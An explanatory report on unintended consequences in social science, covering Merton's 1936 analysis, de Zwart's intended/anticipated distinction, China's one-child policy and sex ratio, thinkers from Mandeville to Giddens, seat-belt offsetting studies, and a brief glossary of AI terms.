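# Unintended consequences of purposeful action: the idea in social science and its application to artificial intelligence

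## What counts as an unintended consequence?

An unintended consequence is a result that the person or organisation taking an action did not aim for. Social scientists have studied such results since the eighteenth century, and in 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published the first systematic analysis of them, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton used "purposive action" to mean action that someone chooses from among alternatives to reach an end. The idea has since spread to economics, public policy and, more recently, discussion of artificial intelligence.

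A doctor may prescribe a strong painkiller to relieve a patient's pain, knowing that it will probably cause drowsiness and warning the patient about it. The drowsiness is expected but unintended, because the doctor would choose an equally good drug without that effect if one existed. If the patient also develops a rash from an allergy that neither of them knew about, the rash is both unintended and unexpected. People ordinarily call both effects "unintended consequences", although the doctor made a decision only about the drowsiness.

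Frank de Zwart, in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), put this difference into a table that crosses what an actor intends with what the actor anticipates. With the prescription filled in, it looks like this:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The pain goes away | The patient is drowsy |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | The patient gets a rash |

The cell for intended but unanticipated consequences is empty because nobody can intend a result they haven't thought of. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, object that this holds only if consequences are all or nothing. A policy may deliver more of the intended benefit than its planners forecast, and they put that excess in the empty cell. De Zwart could answer that the planners did anticipate the benefit and only underestimated its size.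 The point about quantity is stronger for harms, since planners may foresee a kind of harm but badly underestimate how large it will be.

The word "anticipated" is also ambiguous. A surgeon who operates as a last resort intends to save the patient but expects the patient to die. If the patient lives, the surgeon saw that result as possible but did not predict it. So the cell for intended but unanticipated results stays empty only if anticipating a result means seeing it as possible. By that definition, a side effect that affects one patient in ten thousand also counts as anticipated if the doctor knows about it, which is a rather broad use of the word.

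De Zwart's main complaint is that using "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms leaves only two categories, results the actor wanted and results that surprised the actor. The drowsiness fits neither. In practice, writers group it with the rash and so overlook the decision to accept it, which is also why "unintended consequences" makes such a convenient excuse. De Zwart calls a result that is foreseen, unwanted and accepted anyway a permitted outcome. Moral philosophers have long argued over when a person may accept such an outcome, under the name of the doctrine of double effect.

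"Unintended consequences" is now a standard synonym for "unanticipated consequences". De Zwart found about 110,000 hits on Google Scholar for the first phrase and some 15,000 for the second, and a sociology dictionary has a single entry titled *Unintended or unanticipated consequences*. In computing, *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an interview study with 20 computer scientists, kept the familiar phrase but defined it to cover both foreseen and unforeseen effects. That broad sense is the useful one, so long as "unanticipated" keeps its narrower meaning. The definition also includes effects that researchers could have foreseen and did not address. De Zwart's table sorts results by what the actor did foresee, so it has no separate category for effects that a careless actor failed to foresee.

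The table also does not separate good results from bad. Merton warned that undesired effects are not always undesirable, since people may welcome a result they did not seek. Aspirin, which people took for pain, also makes blood less likely to clot and so helps to prevent heart attacks, which is an unexpected benefit. An irrigation scheme may increase harvests but also spread waterborne disease, which is an unexpected harm. Over the years, it may also leave so much salt in the soil that harvests shrink. This is a perverse effect, a result opposite to the one intended, because the scheme was meant to increase harvests.

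De Zwart describes the unintended cells as containing things nobody wants, and Singh and Kotasthane only partly correct this. They add unforeseen benefits, such as the spread of digital payments after a government withdraws banknotes to fight tax evasion, but their category for foreseen side effects still contains only negative ones. Neither version covers foreseen benefits that weren't the aim, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for blood pressure knowing it will also help the patient's migraines. Calling a consequence good or bad also requires saying for whom. The dictionary entry makes this point against Merton's later work, which sorted unintended consequences by whether they were functional or dysfunctional for a social system.

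### The one-child policy and the surplus of boys

De Zwart's best example of a permitted outcome is China's one-child policy, which the government introduced in 1979 to slow population growth. Many families wanted a son. Some parents aborted female fetuses, and others neglected, abandoned or killed infant girls. Without interference, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. According to Brookings' *China's One Child Policy at 30*, the recorded figure in China rose from 108 in 1980 to more than 120.

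Scholars often list the shortage of girls among the policy's unintended consequences, and some also call it unanticipated. De Zwart asks why anyone should presume this. The presumption is natural if one looks only at households, because each couple wanted a son, no couple was trying to change the national sex ratio, and the shortage resulted from their combined choices. But a large part of a government's job is working out what its policies will do.

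De Zwart cites Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who studied how the policy came about. Greenhalgh found that its makers did anticipate a shortage of girls, that party propagandists knew rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters, and that the authorities barred scholars from studying the question. Local officials were told to teach that girls were worth as much as boys. This is good evidence of awareness, but not all of it is equally good evidence of what policymakers expected in 1979. The authorities could have barred the research after the sex ratio had started to change, and policymakers could have known that some couples might kill a daughter without predicting a ratio of 120.

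The means of sex selection also mattered. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (Almond, Li and Zhang, 2013) reports that only 4 per cent of rural counties had an ultrasound machine by 1982. A planner in 1979 who worried about infanticide would have had trouble foreseeing that cheap prenatal scans would soon make sex-selective abortion possible. In Singh and Kotasthane's terms, planners probably anticipated the kind of harm but underestimated its quantity.

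From 1984 the surplus of boys in China was more clearly an outcome the government permitted. That year it began to let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl, the so-called 1.5-child rule, and officials who write a rule around the sex of the firstborn know that parents prefer sons. The concession did not end the surplus. Figures from East Asia Forum, a website on Asian policy, put the ratio at about 119 boys per 100 girls in 1.5-child areas, 115 in the one-child cities and 112 in areas that allowed two children. The areas also differ in wealth and in whether they are rural or urban, but there is a plausible explanation for the pattern. Chinese parents rarely selected the sex of a first child but often selected the sex of a second after a girl, and under the 1.5-child rule every second birth within the quota came after a girl.

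People foresaw other side effects of the policy more clearly. Critics warned at the outset that it would make the population age faster and that officials could not enforce such an unpopular rule without violence, but the government went ahead.

### What did the act cause?

Merton strictly defined the consequences of an act as those parts of the resulting situation that would not have occurred without it. We have so far assumed that the surplus of boys is a consequence of the one-child policy, but it meets this definition only if it would not have occurred without the policy. The definition is counterfactual, so to apply it we must compare the actual world with one in which nobody performed the act, which we cannot observe. Merton called making this comparison causal imputation, and thought that the difficulty arises afresh in every case.

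In China, it is hard to attribute even the intended effect, lower fertility, to the one-child policy. Fertility had already fallen from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979, before the policy could have any effect. The popular claim that the policy averted 400 million births usually rests on the assumption that the earlier, higher rates would otherwise have continued. In *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) weighted 63 other countries so that the mixture resembled China before the policy in fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy and a few other respects. They then followed this "synthetic China" forward and found that its fertility took a path statistically very similar to that of the real China. A milder programme of 1973, which promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, had lowered fertility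 much more than the one-child policy did.

*Pricing Children, Curbing Daughters* (García, 2024) compares women within China and reaches a different answer. It treats the policy as a price on second and third children, which varied with a woman's age and circumstances and averaged 13,900 dollars. A 1 per cent increase in the price lowered the probability of a birth by 0.7 per cent. García estimates that without the price, fertility would be 2.7 children per woman, the same as in 1979, whereas the cross-country study estimates that it would have kept falling. Gietel-Basten and colleagues concede that their cross-country method cannot separate the effect of economic development from a change of attitude between generations. García's estimate depends on how well women's behaviour under different penalties predicts what they would do under none. The disagreement matters for judging the policy's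 side effects, because if the cross-country estimate is right, China accepted them for a very small reduction in births.

The comparison also depends on which act is removed. White, in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, points out that the state had claimed a role in regulating births since the 1950s and had enforced limits since the early 1970s; the limit of one child was new in 1979. Imagining China without the one-child policy is therefore different from imagining it without any birth planning.

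Estimates of the policy's effect on the sex ratio diverge just as widely. Li, Yi and Zhang (2010), in *Estimating the Effect of the One-Child Policy on Sex Ratio Imbalance*, compared the change in the sex ratio where enforcement was strict with the change where it was not. They attributed 94 per cent of the rise in the 1980s to the policy, 57 per cent in the 1990s and 54 per cent for children born in 2001–2005. Almond, Li and Zhang (the same Li) found another cause in land reform. Between 1978 and 1984, China's collective farms handed their land over to individual households to work. The three economists matched the year this began in each of 914 counties with census records. Among second children with an elder sister, the ratio rose from 1.1 boys per girl to 1.3 within four years of the reform. It hardly changed among firstborns or among second children with an elder brother. The timing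 of land reform across counties was almost uncorrelated with that of the birth limits, so the economists could separate the two effects. They credit land reform with about half of the rural rise between 1978 and 1986, or roughly a million missing girls. They think the most likely reason is that farming families had more money and spent some of it on train journeys to cities with ultrasound machines.

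The two estimates, 94 per cent and one half, add up to more than 100 per cent. This is partly because one is national and the other rural, and they cover slightly different years. But even perfect estimates need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a couple will select a son only if the state limits their family and they can afford the scan. By Merton's definition, their choice is then wholly a consequence of each condition, because removing either one would have prevented it.

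Counting the missing girls also requires a baseline, in this case the normal ratio of boys to girls at birth. *Re-examination of son-preference based on attitude structure theory* cites official statistics of 352 million male and 307 million female births between 1980 and 2013. If the normal ratio is 107 boys per 100 girls, about 23 million girls are missing; if it is 103, about 35 million are. Some of these girls may have been alive but unregistered. Babiarz considers this possibility for the years before 1979 in *Population sex imbalance in China before the One-Child Policy*.

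The land reform finding has an odd implication for de Zwart's table. Almond and colleagues say that its role in sex selection went unrecognised for more than thirty years. As a result of land reform, then, the surplus of boys was unanticipated, while as a result of the birth limits it was, at least from 1984, a permitted outcome. A consequence has no cell of its own. It gets one only together with a particular act and a particular actor. (Almond and colleagues also call the surplus a "perverse effect" of development, which is looser than the sense given above. The reform aimed at bigger harvests and got them.)

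### What did the actor want?

Merton's other difficulty is establishing what the purpose was. A rider thrown from a horse can claim afterwards that he meant to dismount, and a government can claim that whatever happened was its plan. Merton thought the problem was less severe for organisations than for individuals, since an organisation usually has to state its goal and procedure, though the statement may be untrue. The best available check is whether the stated purpose makes sense given the action and what else is known about the actor and the situation.

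The one-child policy passes that check easily. The government wanted to hold the population to 1.2 billion by 2000, and the family planning bureau had a target of 1.2 children per woman. Nothing in the record suggests that the government wanted fewer girls in particular. The purposes of local officials are less clear. Gietel-Basten and colleagues note that family planning became the top criterion for evaluating them. An official who pressed women into sterilisation may have wanted to limit China's population or to get a good evaluation, and we can't tell which from the policy's stated goal.

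### Some terms from artificial intelligence

With an AI system, the purpose can lie in still more places, and describing them requires a few terms. A *model* is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as an X-ray or a question, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a paragraph of text. *Training* is the process that sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the model on many examples or practice tasks, scores the results, and changes the numbers slightly to improve the score. The *objective* is the quantity that training increases or decreases. For a model that recommends videos, engineers might choose minutes watched. The company may really want satisfied customers, and the viewer may want to learn to cook, but neither wish enters the calculation unless somebody finds a way to measure it.

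*Deployment* means putting a system into use with real people or organisations. Once a video recommender is deployed, people watch the videos it wrongly recommends, whereas during testing those mistakes are only recorded in a report.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can send an email itself, but if a model only drafts the email, a person still reads it and decides whether to send it.

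## Where did the idea come from, and what did Merton argue?

The shortage of girls in China came from the separate decisions of many couples. Early writing on unintended consequences was mostly about results like this, where many people pursuing their own ends jointly produce something none of them intended. Unlike the demographers, the early writers were usually trying to explain something good.

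### Bees and merchants

In 1705 Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, published a satirical poem, *The Grumbling Hive*, and later built a book around it, *The Fable of the Bees*. The bees are rich, powerful and dishonest. Lawyers stir up quarrels for the fees, doctors care more about fame than about patients, and ministers rob the crown. Although "every Part was full of Vice", the hive as a whole was a paradise.

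The hive prospers because vice creates work. Luxury and pride each employ a million of the poor, and crime keeps jailers and locksmiths busy. The bees still complain about fraud, until the god Jove loses patience and makes them all honest. Debtors then pay before anyone sues them, courtiers live on their salaries, and the fashionable wear one suit for a year. Bees who had lived off the old spending lose their jobs and find every other trade full. The few who remain are poor but contented, and they move into a hollow tree.

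The poem describes two unintended consequences. The bees' selfishness brings about general prosperity, and the honesty they asked for ruins that prosperity. Later writers took up the first much more than the second, although the second is closer to what people now mean when they say a reform had unintended consequences.

Mandeville's economic argument assumes that money not spent on luxury goes unspent. This can happen in a slump, but in ordinary times people who give up their coaches may buy something else or lend the money to someone who will. Adam Smith objected that Mandeville created his paradox by treating every passion as wholly vicious. Mandeville himself did not think that vice would do good if left alone. In the poem, he compared it to a vine, which chokes other plants until somebody cuts it back and ties it up, and he wrote that justice must restrain vice in the same way.

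Smith's version of the idea does not depend on vice. His famous sentence about an invisible hand, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), comes from a chapter against restrictions on imports, where he imagines a merchant deciding where to put his capital. If profits are about equal, the merchant prefers to trade at home, where he can watch his goods, knows whom to trust and understands the law. A merchant in Amsterdam who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, and wine the other way, will bring part of both cargoes through Amsterdam to have them in view, even though he pays to load and unload them twice. Capital at home, Smith argued, employs more of the country's people. The merchant also wants the largest profit, so he puts his capital where the product will be worth most, which raises the country's annual income because that income is the value of everything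 it produces. He therefore increases the country's employment and income while intending only his own security and gain.

Smith was more careful about this than many people who quote him. He wrote that the merchant "frequently" serves society better by pursuing his own interest than by trying to serve it, and that it is not "always the worse" for society that he had no such aim. He also wrote that the merchant does not know how much he is promoting the public interest, so the merchant could still suspect that he is promoting it a little. The phrase "invisible hand" was not a settled doctrine. The economist Wight counts three invisible hands in Smith's work: one in a discussion of superstition in early religions, one in an account of how the wealth of the rich reaches the poor, and this one.

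The import chapter also describes a very different kind of unintended consequence. A government bans foreign goods to make the country richer, but Smith argued that the ban generally makes it poorer, because it draws capital into making things that people could buy more cheaply from abroad. For example, good wine can be made in Scotland with hothouses, but at about thirty times the price of imported wine. This is a perverse effect of one deliberate act by an organisation with a stated goal, and it is much less famous than the invisible hand.

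### Institutions without a designer

Adam Ferguson, who taught philosophy in Edinburgh, applied the same idea to law and government. He wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law.

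Ferguson did not expect the results to be good. He wrote that the first man to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy people would later use to take his possessions and arrogant people would use to demand his service. He also wrote that even the most refined politicians do not always know where their projects are leading the state.

Ferguson also thought people believe in wise founders, such as Romulus at Rome and Lycurgus at Sparta, because they are used to pairing a work with an author and so read a plan into something learned only by experience. This is a good point about legends, but he pushed it too far when he denied that people ever form a constitution by agreement or copy a government from a plan. Twenty years after his book appeared, delegates in Philadelphia wrote the constitution of the United States. In Ferguson's favour,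 they made no provision for political parties, which were soon running the government.

Ferguson said little about the harder question of how a useful institution can arise without anyone planning it. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, called this perhaps the most curious problem in the social sciences. His *Investigations into the Method of the Social Sciences* (1883) separated institutions that people create by agreement or legislation from those, such as language, markets and money, that arise without a common decision. We can explain a statute by finding out what the legislators wanted and what means they had, but we cannot explain money this way if no legislator invented it.

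Many of Menger's contemporaries were content to say that such institutions grow "organically", as plants do. In the translation that Bulle published in *Methodological Individualism* (2024), Menger compares these contemporaries to a naturalist who explains the origin of organisms by their "natural growth". He thought a real explanation had to start from what individuals want and do.

Menger tries to meet this standard in his account of money. A farmer takes grain to market and wants an axe, but the smith doesn't need grain. The farmer notices that almost everyone accepts cattle, so he trades his grain for a cow he has no use for, then trades the cow for the axe. Other people see that this works and copy him. As more of them accept cattle to pass them on, cattle become still easier to pass on. Eventually everyone accepts them, and cattle have become money without anyone setting out to create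 it.

The steps make sense, but it is doubtful that money began this way. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that no one had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone seen money emerge from one. Menger still showed that money *could* arise without a plan, which is enough to refute the argument that a useful institution must have had a designer.

The case that mattered most to Merton came from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), Weber argued that the Puritans and similar Protestants worked hard because they regarded work as a religious duty, and spent little because they regarded luxury as a sin. This made them rich, and wealth then tempted them or their children away from the austere life that had produced it. Weber thought that the reformers cared about saving souls and had neither foreseen nor wanted much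 of what their teaching did to the economy.

Economists still argue about whether Weber had the right cause. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found in 2009 that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but that higher literacy could account for the gap. Protestants had taught people to read so they could read the Bible. If this is correct, Weber was wrong about asceticism, but the prosperity was still an unintended consequence of the Reformation.

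### What Merton changed

Merton was 26 when his article appeared in 1936. *On Merton's Legacy and Contemporary Sociology* (Calhoun, 2010) lists it among the pieces Merton wrote as a graduate student, along with others on the rate of industrial invention and the history of Arab thought. His dissertation, on how Puritanism encouraged early modern science, also dealt with an unintended consequence.

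The article opens with the complaint that almost every major social thinker had touched on the problem, but under so many different names that nobody had noticed it was one problem. Theologians had called it Providence, and the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had called it the heterogony of ends. Merton thought the religious versions had done particular damage. A believer who attributes an unexpected result to the will of God has no reason to look for any other cause, and the same is true of someone who blames fate. (Smith's invisible hand is not much of an explanation either, if one forgets the pages about the merchant that come before it.)

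Merton also distinguished individual action from formally organised action, in which people form an association to reach a common purpose. He thought organised action was easier to study because its purposes are usually on record. The distinction also affects what we expect people to foresee. Nobody expects a merchant in Amsterdam to forecast the national income of Holland, but if a ministry announces a goal and the opposite happens, it is natural to ask why its officials didn't see that coming. Merton's article is mostly a list of possible answers to that question.

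However, he did not entirely follow his own advice. Most of his examples come from the older literature and concern merchants, believers and families, but hardly any concern an organisation with a written plan.

### Why people fail to anticipate

The first factor on Merton's list is ignorance, which he divided into different kinds. He attributed some results to chance, meaning that they depend on so many interacting circumstances that no one could predict them. In other cases people know the range of possible results and even the odds of each, but can't say which will occur this time. A doctor may know that a drug helps seven patients in ten without knowing whether it will help the next one. Merton's explanation is that we predict by putting a new situation in the same category as old ones, and no two situations are ever quite the same. The historian Muller quotes this passage at length in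 *A Mertonian Toolkit*.

People also reasonably act without knowledge they could get. Many decisions can't wait, and even when they can, finding out takes time and energy that people need for other things. Merton remarked that an economy made up of social engineers would be no more practicable than one made up of laundrymen. He had little patience with people who used these limits as an excuse for not thinking at all, but he accepted that it is sometimes right to act before the uncertainty is gone.

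The second factor is error. People may misjudge the present situation, draw the wrong inference about the future, choose the wrong action, or choose the right action but carry it out badly. Merton was most interested in errors that come from habit. An action that has worked many times becomes automatic, and the person stops checking whether the conditions that made it work still hold. A doctor may keep prescribing an antibiotic that has worked for years after the local bacteria have become resistant to it. He also counted it as an error to attend to only part of a situation, which can range from carelessness to an obsessive refusal to consider some element of it. Engineers who measure the water and the harvest but not the salt in the soil make this mistake.

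Merton called the third factor the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else the action will do. He took a fanciful example from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, in which men carried women into caves to have sex out of God's sight and thereby founded the family. He also used Smith's merchant and the example of couples who limit their families for economic reasons. These couples also change the number and ages of the siblings their children grow up with and, if enough couples do it, the growth of the population.

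A strong interest can make people calculate more carefully, since they have more to lose. Merton agreed, but thought that wanting something badly also produces bias. The merchant is therefore a strange example here. He calculates carefully, and would presumably invest the same way if he learned that his investments helped the country. Bias isn't needed to explain why he overlooks the public benefit, since it has no bearing on his decision.

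It is also unclear how deliberate this inattention is. In Muller's account, the actor "purposefully chooses to ignore" the side effects. Someone who does this must already suspect they exist, as the Chinese authorities presumably did when they stopped scholars from studying what birth limits would do to girls. That is much closer to accepting a harm than to being surprised by it. Merton's phrase better fits a general so intent on taking a town that he never thinks about the winter.

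Merton's fourth factor, basic values, also keeps people from considering further consequences, but in this case because they feel obliged to act whatever happens. His example was Weber's Puritans, who worked and saved out of duty. Their devotion made them wealthy, and the wealth then weakened their devotion. Merton concluded that acting on a value can set off changes that destroy it.

But Weber's own text gives a reason to doubt the example. Weber quoted John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion declined wherever riches increased. Weber added that the leaders of such movements fully understood this paradox. Wesley still told his followers to work and save, and to give away as much as they could. He therefore permitted the wealth, in de Zwart's sense, and had a plan for limiting the damage. Wesley was writing in the eighteenth century, however, and the first Calvinists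 may not have foreseen the wealth. A way of life can have a consequence that one generation does not anticipate and a later one permits.

The last factor on the list is public prediction, which can change what people do and so make itself false.

The list is useful, but it mixes faults in the actor's beliefs (ignorance and error) with reasons for those faults (interest and values). A minister in a hurry to win an election may fail to commission a study and so remain ignorant of a side effect, which is a case of both interest and ignorance. The list also explains only failures to anticipate, so it doesn't cover a government that knows exactly what harm its policy will do.

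Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reviewed how sociologists had treated Merton's list and found that some accepted it, some extended it or absorbed it into their own schemes, some applied it to a different subject, and some replaced it with another author's. They rarely referred to one another's changes or seemed to know about them. Mica calls the paper a review of an "unheld debate".

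### "If we had only known enough"

After a policy goes wrong, people often say that they could have foreseen the result if they had known enough. Merton pointed out that this is a tautology, because "enough" here means "enough to foresee the result". It would be true of any surprise, including one that nobody could have avoided. He thought the claim was popular partly because it is optimistic, since it seems to imply that more research will end surprises, and partly because simple ignorance does cause some of them.

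To make a claim that could be false, one has to name the missing fact and ask who could have found it out and how much effort it would have taken. Chinese planners in 1979 could not have found out how soon ultrasound machines would spread, but they could have asked almost anyone and learned that rural couples wanted sons.

Merton was writing in the 1930s, during the New Deal in the United States and the five-year plans in the Soviet Union, but he did not turn his analysis into an argument against planning. He wrote that no blanket statement for or against the feasibility of all social planning was justified, and that one would first have to classify the types of action and organisation and then generalise about each type separately. He didn't produce that classification himself. His factors are not an argument for leaving things alone either, because merchants and parents make mistakes through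 habit, haste and duty, just as government ministries do.

### Rain dances and political machines

In 1949 Merton returned to the subject, this time starting with an established practice and asking what it did for the people who kept it up. In the revised edition, *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) defines a function as a consequence that helps a person, group or society to adjust or adapt. A manifest function is one the participants intend, and a latent function is one they neither intend nor recognise.

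Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. Meteorologists agree that the ceremony does not bring rain. Merton objected that calling it superstition is name-calling and does not explain why the Hopi continue it. The ceremony also brings scattered members of the group together for a common activity, and its latent function would be the stronger sense of belonging that this may create.

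He made the same point with the Hawthorne studies, a series of experiments at a Western Electric factory. Researchers there spent two and a half years testing whether brighter light made workers more productive. Output rose both in the group whose lighting they changed and in the control group. The researchers considered only later what the experiment itself was doing to the workers' relations with one another and with the people watching them. Merton compared the researchers to meteorologists studying a rain dance. But in 2011 the economists Steven Levitt and John List, who had recovered the original lighting data, reported that it did not show the dramatic patterns in the usual story, though they found fainter signs that the workers had responded to being in an experiment.

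Merton's longest case was the political machine, a party organisation that ran many American cities through a boss and a network of local agents. Reformers saw it as plain corruption. Merton asked why it kept coming back after they had defeated it. The machine found jobs, food and legal help for poor families without the questions a welfare office would ask. It gave businesses a single person to deal with in a city where formal power was scattered among many offices. It also offered careers to ambitious immigrants who were shut out of more respectable ones. Merton concluded that throwing out the boss would not work for long unless the reformers provided another way to meet these needs.

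That is good advice, but the political machine is a poor example of a *latent* function. Merton quoted a Boston ward leader as saying that people in every ward needed somebody they could go to for help, whatever they had done. The leader recognised this function and intended it, because grateful people would vote for the machine, so it was hidden only from the reformers.

The definition also omits effects that are unintended but recognised, which are neither manifest nor latent. Muller includes them by describing latent functions as unintended *or* unrecognised, and gives the example of the American armed forces as a route out of poverty. This would not count under Merton's stricter wording, since recruits and recruiters both know about it.

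### Elster's objection

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argued in several works from 1979 onwards that even if the rain ceremony does hold the Hopi together, this does not explain why they perform it. The benefit comes after the ceremony, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause. Elster held that a benefit explains a practice only if the practice produces it, the group gains from it, nobody intends it, nobody recognises the connection, and the benefit somehow keeps the practice going. Sociologists usually showed the first two or so and assumed the last.

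Biologists can meet the last condition. A thick coat keeps a bear warm, warm bears leave more cubs, and the cubs inherit thick coats. Something similar might be true of the ceremony. Perhaps villages that gave it up drifted apart, and only those that kept it survived to be studied. Or perhaps people enjoyed the gathering and came back the next year, though in that case they knew what they were getting from it and the function was hardly latent. Either explanation could be checked against the history of the villages, unlike the bare statement that the ceremony promotes solidarity.

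The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before knowing the mechanism. Naturalists could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them to fly, decades before Darwin explained how this could happen. If societies adopted a practice whenever it would benefit them, and not otherwise, that regularity would be evidence that the benefit explains the practice. Elster answered that without a mechanism one can't rule out a third factor that causes both the practice and the conditions in which it is useful. Cohen seems right in principle, but his reply doesn't justify explaining the rain dance by its effects, because Merton gave one case and no regularity.

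In Merton's defence, he mostly presented latent functions as a way to find things an observer would otherwise miss, and that use requires no mechanism. But he also suggested that they help explain why apparently useless practices persist, and Elster's objection holds against that claim. Menger had made essentially the same complaint about the word "organic".

### Spontaneous order and after

Merton's footnote on his predecessors, which Muller reproduces, includes Machiavelli, Vico, Smith, Marx and Weber, but not Mandeville, Ferguson or Menger. Those three owe much of their place in the standard history to Friedrich Hayek, an economist of Menger's Austrian school, who titled an essay with a version of Ferguson's phrase about human action and human design.

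Hayek called an order that arises without a designer a spontaneous order. He illustrated it with a path through rough country. The first people to cross each choose what looks like the easiest way. Every crossing makes that way a little easier for the next person, until there is a clear track that no one decided to make. Hayek thought that prices work in a similar way. They respond to facts scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, all of which a planning office could never collect. This is a stronger claim than Merton's about ignorance, since in Hayek's view the planner lacks knowledge that no single person could ever have.

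An outcome that emerges without design isn't necessarily good. A path may run through a bog because the first traveller was lost, and the Chinese sex ratio emerged from household decisions, as prices do. In his later work Hayek argued that groups with better customs had tended to grow and displace others. His argument has the form Elster demanded, a functional explanation with a mechanism, but it needs a good deal of historical evidence about which groups grew and why.

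Karl Popper, a philosopher and a friend of Hayek's, thought the main task of the social sciences was to study unintended consequences. Bulle notes that both men developed their views in the early 1940s, in articles for the journal *Economica* that argued against the idea that history follows laws. Popper's example was a man who wants to buy a house in a village. He doesn't want to raise the price of houses, but by entering the market as a buyer he does. Popper used such cases against what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the belief that every war or slump must have been wanted by somebody. He was less hostile to planning than Hayek and recommended reforms small enough that people could notice the unwanted results and correct them.

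In *Effets pervers et ordre social* (1977), the French sociologist Raymond Boudon returned to the combined effects of separate actions, mostly to ask why they turn out badly. A student who stays in education for two more years gets a better job, but if every student does so, employers raise their requirements and no one gains an advantage from the extra years. Boudon called such results perverse effects. He used the term for any effect of combined actions that the actors had not sought, even a welcome one, so his sense is much broader than the one used in this report.

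Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, was more interested in how unintended consequences become the conditions for later action. People who speak English correctly do so on purpose, but they also unintentionally help preserve the language that future speakers will depend on. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens used this idea to do without latent functions altogether. People act for their own reasons, and the results shape what they do next, so an explanation doesn't have to claim that society required any of it.

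### How "unanticipated" became "unintended"

Nobody would expect Mandeville's bees, Menger's traders or Popper's house buyer to forecast the combined result of their actions. Either word therefore describes that result well enough, and writers in this tradition had little reason to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal when the subject is a government with a planning staff, and Merton had moved the discussion toward such cases.

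Merton chose "unanticipated" for his 1936 title, and his factors all concern failures to anticipate. He was less strict in his later essay on functions, where he contrasted the study of "unintended consequences" with the study of "anticipated consequences", as though the two words were opposites. Muller gives the 1936 title with "unanticipated", but some paragraphs later calls it the essay on unintended consequences. Calhoun, introducing a volume on Merton's legacy, lists the article as "The Unintended Consequences of Purposive Social Action".

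## How do well-meant interventions go wrong, and how often?

Merton's factors explain why people fail to anticipate a bad result, but not how a sensible action produces one. Social scientists have since described several ways this can happen. In each case, it matters how much of the intended benefit remains. Suppose a safety rule would save 100 lives a year if nobody changed how they drove. If drivers become careless and this causes 30 extra deaths a year, the rule still saves 70 lives, which is a partial offset. If carelessness causes 100 extra deaths, the rule saves no lives overall. The rule has backfired, or produced a perverse effect, only if carelessness causes more than 100 extra deaths. People often cite evidence of a partial offset as if it showed that a policy had backfired.

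### Seat belts and careless driving

In 1966 the United States passed its first car safety law, which led to rules requiring seat belts and other protective devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the devices. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked for this benefit in the death figures and could not find it.

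In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers weigh the risk of a crash against the benefit of arriving sooner. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, so some drivers go faster or pay less attention, and they crash more often. The belt still protects the people inside the car, but not the pedestrians they hit. Peltzman estimated that the extra deaths cancelled almost the whole saving, which makes this a full offset and not a perverse effect. Drivers have exchanged some safety for speed, so the result isn't a pure loss for them, but pedestrians gain nothing.

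Most later studies found that careless driving offset less of the benefit of car safety devices than Peltzman had estimated. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but much too little to cancel the benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

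Laws that made people *wear* seat belts allowed a better test because American states adopted them at different times, beginning with New York in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Belts cannot protect these people, so more of them would be expected to die if belts made drivers careless.

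Some earlier researchers had found that deaths rose with seat belt use, but they couldn't tell whether belts were the cause. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause no deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that resulted from seat belt laws. They found fewer deaths inside cars and no significant change in deaths outside them. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the government had forecast.

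*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced the death rate inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. The main models again showed no effect on people outside cars, though a few alternative versions did show an increase. In Cohen and Einav's period, about 35,000 people died inside cars each year and 5,000 outside them. A 5 per cent reduction inside cars would save about 1,750 lives a year, so deaths outside would have to rise by more than a third to cancel the benefit. Economists could miss a small increase in these figures, but probably not one that large.

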